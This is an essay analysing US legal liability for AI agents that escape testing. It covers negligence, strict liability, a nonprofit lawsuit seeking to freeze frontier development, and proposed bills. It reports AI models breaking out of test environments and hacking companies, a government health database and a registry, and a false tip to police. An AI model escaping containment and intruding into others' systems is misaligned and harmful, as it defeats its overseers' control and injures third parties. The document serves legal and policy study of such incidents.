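On July 16 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in but did not know who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it was responsible. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the intruder also reached a client of Modal, another technology firm. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

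Accounts of the Hugging Face incident differ. OpenAI described an internal evaluation, but Soham Mehta, a think-tank researcher, told a congressional panel that the agents were in a training run that lasted from May to July, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panel*. The difference would matter to a court because it affects how much time the company had to notice.

More cases became public in the autumn. The table includes two listed in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a lawsuit by the non-profit Irreplaceable Education Fund and three allies.

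| Incident | Reported effect | Who might sue |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems (OpenAI's role unconfirmed) | Sign-ups paused | The registry's operator |
| Hugging Face and Modal's client (OpenAI) | Intrusion into their systems | Both businesses |
| Three companies (Anthropic) | Intrusion during a test | The three companies |
| Australian government health database (OpenAI) | Unauthorised access | The government, and patients if their data leaked |
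| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | A false tip about an unsolved murder | The city, or anyone the police wrongly suspected |

Nobody is known to have been physically injured. Most of the loss is probably the cost of finding the intruder and repairing the damage, which makes claims more difficult. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year, but it generally requires that somebody broke in on purpose, and an engineer who starts a test expecting the model to stay inside it does not intend a break-in.

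A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but courts seldom allow one for purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near Los Angeles recover income lost because of a gas leak. By the same reasoning, Hugging Face might recover for damage to its own systems, but a start-up that lost a customer because it couldn't join RubyGems that week probably could not. The hospital's patients would have stronger claims than either, because they suffered physical harm.

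Developers may try to pass such costs to the businesses that use their agents. Dickinson Wright quotes a major provider's terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term does not protect a developer whose own staff were running the agent, as OpenAI's were in July.

### Negligence and the published safety frameworks

Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said on a panel, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." A lawyer's hardest task in a negligence case is showing what a careful company would have done, and that may be getting easier. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to publish could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care, as Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* pointed out before the bill became law.

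Since *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), California courts have let juries consider a defendant's own safety rules as evidence of the care it should have taken, though the rules aren't conclusive. A company also can't escape liability by showing that its rivals were just as lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm that radio reports would have warned the crews about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

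Suppose the developer in the hospital case had published a promise to watch every security test and cut the model's connection within an hour of any escape. If the model attacked on a Friday evening and nobody looked at the logs until Monday, the patients would have a strong case. If the developer had promised only "appropriate monitoring", the patients could point to stricter promises by its competitors. If every developer's promises were that vague, the patients would need experts to persuade the jury that the whole industry was careless.

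The July incident would raise similar questions. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation. There can be a good reason for this, since a test of the most harm a model could do reveals little if the model refuses the tasks. But leaving safeguards off makes an accident more likely, so under the Hand formula it justifies spending more on other precautions. The Irreplaceable Education Fund alleges that OpenAI did not discover the attack until days later. If that is true, a jury might well ask why nobody was monitoring the evaluation.

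The next developer to lose control of an agent will be easier to sue, because it can hardly claim that the escape was unforeseeable. A RAND primer, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), had already concluded that developers faced considerable liability for large-scale harm, particularly if they neglected the industry's best safety practices. It also found that rigorous precautions could reduce that liability.

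Shavell pointed out in 1980 that negligence makes a company take care but does not make it consider whether the activity is worth doing at all. Suppose a test is worth $3 million to a developer but carries an expected $5 million of harm to strangers, even with every sensible precaution. Under negligence, a developer that took those precautions would owe nothing, so it would run the test, and society would lose $2 million on average. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay the $5 million and would cancel the test.

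### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

American law already imposes strict liability for some dangerous activities, under a rule that began with the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to seal some old shafts beneath it, and the water burst through into Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The House of Lords held Rylands liable even though he had not been careless himself. Under the ruling, someone who brings onto their land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does escape, provided the use of the land is "non-natural".

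American courts turned this into a rule about *abnormally dangerous activities*, such as blasting. Under the American Law Institute's current summary, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

Internal testing of a frontier model could meet the second requirement, depending largely on how a judge describes the activity. Thousands of companies test software, but only a handful test models that can break into a hospital's computer systems, and do so with some of the safeguards switched off. The situation also closely resembles that of the reservoir in Rylands, since in both cases the harm comes from something the owner meant to keep in.

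The first requirement is harder to meet. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and the railroad wanted to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable. Judge Richard Posner refused because ordinary care would have prevented the leak, which made negligence the right claim. An AI developer could similarly argue that a properly isolated network would have contained the model.

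The defence that reasonable care prevents escapes could lose the developer the case, because the patients would then ask why it hadn't sealed the network properly. The developer would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care unless someone else, such as a testing partner, had been careless. If it argued instead that no known precaution would have worked, it would help the patients prove that the test was abnormally dangerous. The patients would also quote executives who have said that nobody can reliably control these systems.

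The rule covers physical harm, so it would help the patients far more than it would help a company whose data an agent had copied. A judge might also doubt that the risk was "highly significant" if developers had run thousands of similar tests without hurting anyone. The patients could answer that a risk of very severe harm can be significant even if the harm is unlikely.

A public chatbot would almost certainly fail the test because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, even though only a few companies make them. The American Law Institute similarly treats supplying electricity as a common activity, although few companies do it, because nearly everybody benefits from it. Someone hurt by a chatbot would do better to argue that it was a defective product.

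No American court seems to have applied the rule to an AI model, but a legislature could settle the matter by statute. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models. A victim would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. According to the institute's summary, victims could bring class actions, developers could not force them into private arbitration, and contracts requiring others to cover a developer's losses would be void. The bill would leave existing claims in place. Because it covers only catastrophic harm, it would not have applied to any known event in 2026.

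### The lawsuit to freeze frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four non-profits asked a court in San Francisco for an *injunction*, a court order that would stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the children's safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are not seeking damages in their complaint. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants the freeze to last until the technology is "under control" and Americans have a say in its future (Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*).

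The nonprofit groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a business practice that breaks another law as unfair competition. The other law in this case is *public nuisance*, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's health, safety or use of property. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the plaintiffs rely on both past incidents and the potential for future harm.

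Many of the plaintiffs' best quotations come from the defendants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there is about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Statements like these make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but a chief executive's guess about the future does not prove that a particular test is a nuisance today.

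Public nuisance claims against manufacturers have had mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint they had promoted for home use despite knowing its dangers. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids, partly because it did not want courts to regulate a lawful product through nuisance law. The California precedent is more useful to the non-profits, but in that case local governments sued over paint already on people's walls.

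The companies will probably first challenge the non-profits' *standing*, their right to bring the case. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Diverting resources can be enough in California, where the state's Supreme Court in 2023 let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because its staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy, separately from preparing the lawsuit.

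The companies can reply that these groups would have spent the money on AI anyway. This argument is strongest against the Alliance for Secure AI, which exists to oppose unsafe AI, and weakest against Heat Initiative, which could show that work on frontier models took staff away from child safety. Suing in state court helps all four groups, because the US Supreme Court held in a 2024 case about abortion pills that an organisation cannot gain standing in federal court simply by spending money to oppose what a defendant does.

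The companies are also likely to argue that the case is not *ripe*, meaning that it depends on events that may never happen. This argument is strong against the claims about human extinction but weak against claims about break-ins that the companies have admitted. For the break-ins, the plaintiffs must still show that the conduct is likely to continue. The companies will say they have fixed the problem, but a voluntary fix may not satisfy a judge. When Florida asked a court in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It resumed training on October 1, and Florida's request was still pending when the non-profits sued.

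A judge might also leave this decision to elected officials. OpenAI made a similar argument in an earlier federal suit by a Hawaii resident who wanted ChatGPT barred from the state until the company showed it was safe. According to the plaintiff's article in Today Headline, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the company called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president. The argument has some force against a general freeze, because a judge would have to define an "advanced" model, keep checking the definition as the technology changed, and accept that the order would not bind developers elsewhere.

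An order that banned only security tests on networks connected to the internet would avoid most of these difficulties. It would respond to something that has already happened, and an inspector could check whether the companies obeyed. If the non-profits win anything, they will more likely win such an order than the freeze they requested.

Meta declined to comment on the day of the filing, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

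### What Congress might change

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather keep AI safe through lawsuits than through new rules, but that experts doubt existing American law covers rogue agents. Several members of Congress have proposed laws to fill the gap. The table shows where the main proposals stood in early December 2026, when none had become law.

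| Proposal | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties; government testing and safety standards | House discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| AI LEAD Act | AI systems count as products, and injured people can sue in federal court | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents without reasonable safeguards | Announced by two senators in October 2026 |
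| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release of an advanced model | Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | House bill, revised in November 2026 |

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule fits the hospital case most closely. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If Congress passed such a rule without requiring proof of carelessness, the patients would have to prove only that the model attacked the booking system, that nobody intended the attack, and that it injured them.

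Much would depend on the rule's final wording. Suppose a customer tells an agent to get a competitor's price list, and the agent breaks into the competitor's computers. The developer didn't intend the break-in, but the customer may have welcomed it. The drafters would have to say whose intention counts. They would also have to decide whether a third party can recover purely financial losses, which were probably the main kind in 2026. The rule would not help Bowen Wan's parents, because Wan was using the chatbot herself.

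Her parents would gain more from the AI LEAD Act, proposed by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley. The act would settle whether a chatbot is a product. Individuals, groups of claimants and attorneys general could sue a developer over design flaws, missing warnings, broken express warranties or an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer could be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. But product liability normally applies to products a company has sold or supplied. A model that escapes from a laboratory before release may not qualify, so the act might not help the hospital's patients.

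Hawley's later bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, directly addresses hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This is essentially a negligence standard with prison as a possible penalty. Liability would not depend on whether anyone at the company meant to break in, but both sides would still argue over what safeguards were reasonable.

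Other drafts overlap with these. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would allow negligence and strict liability claims even for financial harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). In September, Senate leaders were discussing a duty to design products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks" (Reuters, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).

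All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. His administration has said it prefers lawsuits, so he may be more willing to sign a liability bill than a licensing bill.

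### Could liability do the job alone?

Liability has practical advantages over a new regulator. An article in Lawfare observes that judges can apply negligence law now, whereas a full regulatory regime would probably need Congress to act. Liability also does not require anyone to predict how a model will fail. The developer pays for whatever harm results, so it has a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of.

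A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI adds that a developer facing strict liability must consider how to make its system safe, while one subject only to detailed rules can limit itself to complying with them. This is a good reason to keep liability even where there are detailed rules, but it assumes that the developer will still exist to pay damages and that the victims will be alive to sue.

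Damages cannot remedy the worst accidents. They can pay for a hospital's lost records, but they cannot bring back the dead or recall an engineered disease, and nobody could sue after human extinction. The harm would exceed what any company could pay long before it reached that scale.

Lawsuits are also slow. Derek Mobley's case against Workday will be four years old at its next major hearing. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that time. By the time a court ruled against one testing method, the company might have moved on to a more dangerous model.

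Shavell thought regulation better than liability under these conditions, and they are good reasons to require someone outside the company to review the most dangerous work beforehand. But the review has to come early enough to cover internal use. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the model that did most of the damage in July was only used internally. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). It might therefore not have covered the incident its sponsors were responding to.

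The SAFE AI Act would be better in this respect because government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Amodei has similarly proposed risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think such reviews are not enough and want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

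Reviewers can make mistakes too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in a blueprint for federal rules rely on methods that don't yet exist. An official could therefore approve a model in good faith on the basis of a poor test. If approval also protected the developer from lawsuits, the victims would bear the losses from that mistake, and the developer would have less reason to look for dangers the test missed.

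Compulsory insurance also works badly without liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that a company has no reason to insure against harming others if it doesn't expect to be liable, and that its premiums will not reflect the risk. The sensible arrangement is to require prior review of dangerous work and let victims sue when the review fails.

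### Innovation and open models

Developers raised their main objections to liability in 2024, over California's SB 1047, which would have let the state's attorney general sue when the most expensive models caused harm. Andrew Ng said the bill would generate lawyers' fees without making AI safer, because the makers of a general-purpose technology could not know what the law required of them. Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress, called the bill well intentioned but ill informed. Myrow reported both views in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*.

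Ng's point is a better objection to vague safety duties than to strict liability, because under strict liability a developer doesn't need to know what a court will consider reasonable. The Institute for Law & AI commentary makes a related reply, that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause.

Strict liability can deter developers from releasing models that would benefit society, because developers don't collect all the benefits they create. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion, give the public another $10 billion of benefits that the developer cannot charge for, and cause $2 billion of harm. Society would be $9 billion better off with the model, but under strict liability the developer would lose $1 billion by releasing it and so would not release it. This argument works well for a medical model that saves lives, but much less well for careless tests,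 since a developer can usually make a test safer without giving up what it learns.

A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead give developers immunity when licensed professionals use their products, as long as the developers publish a description of the model and its key design specifications (PYMNTS). There is some logic in making a doctor responsible for a model's mistake, since the doctor may be able to catch it before it reaches a patient. That reasoning doesn't justify protecting a developer when an AI agent that has escaped human control attacks a hospital, because nobody is in a position to check the agent's actions first.

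Liability is harder to assign for open models. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, the developer cannot monitor how people use it, correct a fault in every copy or switch it off. Other people can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. The experts on Keith's panel thought liability would be difficult to establish after several parties had modified an open model. If the original developer had to pay for all the harm caused by models derived from its own, hardly any company would publish a powerful model, and universities and small firms would lose tools they can study and adapt.

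A complete exemption would be just as hard to defend, because developers know that people routinely remove the safeguards from open models. A fairer rule would base liability on the decision to publish. Patients harmed by an attack on a hospital should be able to sue the developer if its own tests showed that the model could help with such an attack once its safeguards were removed, and it published the model anyway. If a stranger spent months training a harmless model to do something its developer could not have foreseen, the patients should sue the stranger instead. They may never find that person, or the person may be unable to pay, which is a good reason to review the most capable open models before release.
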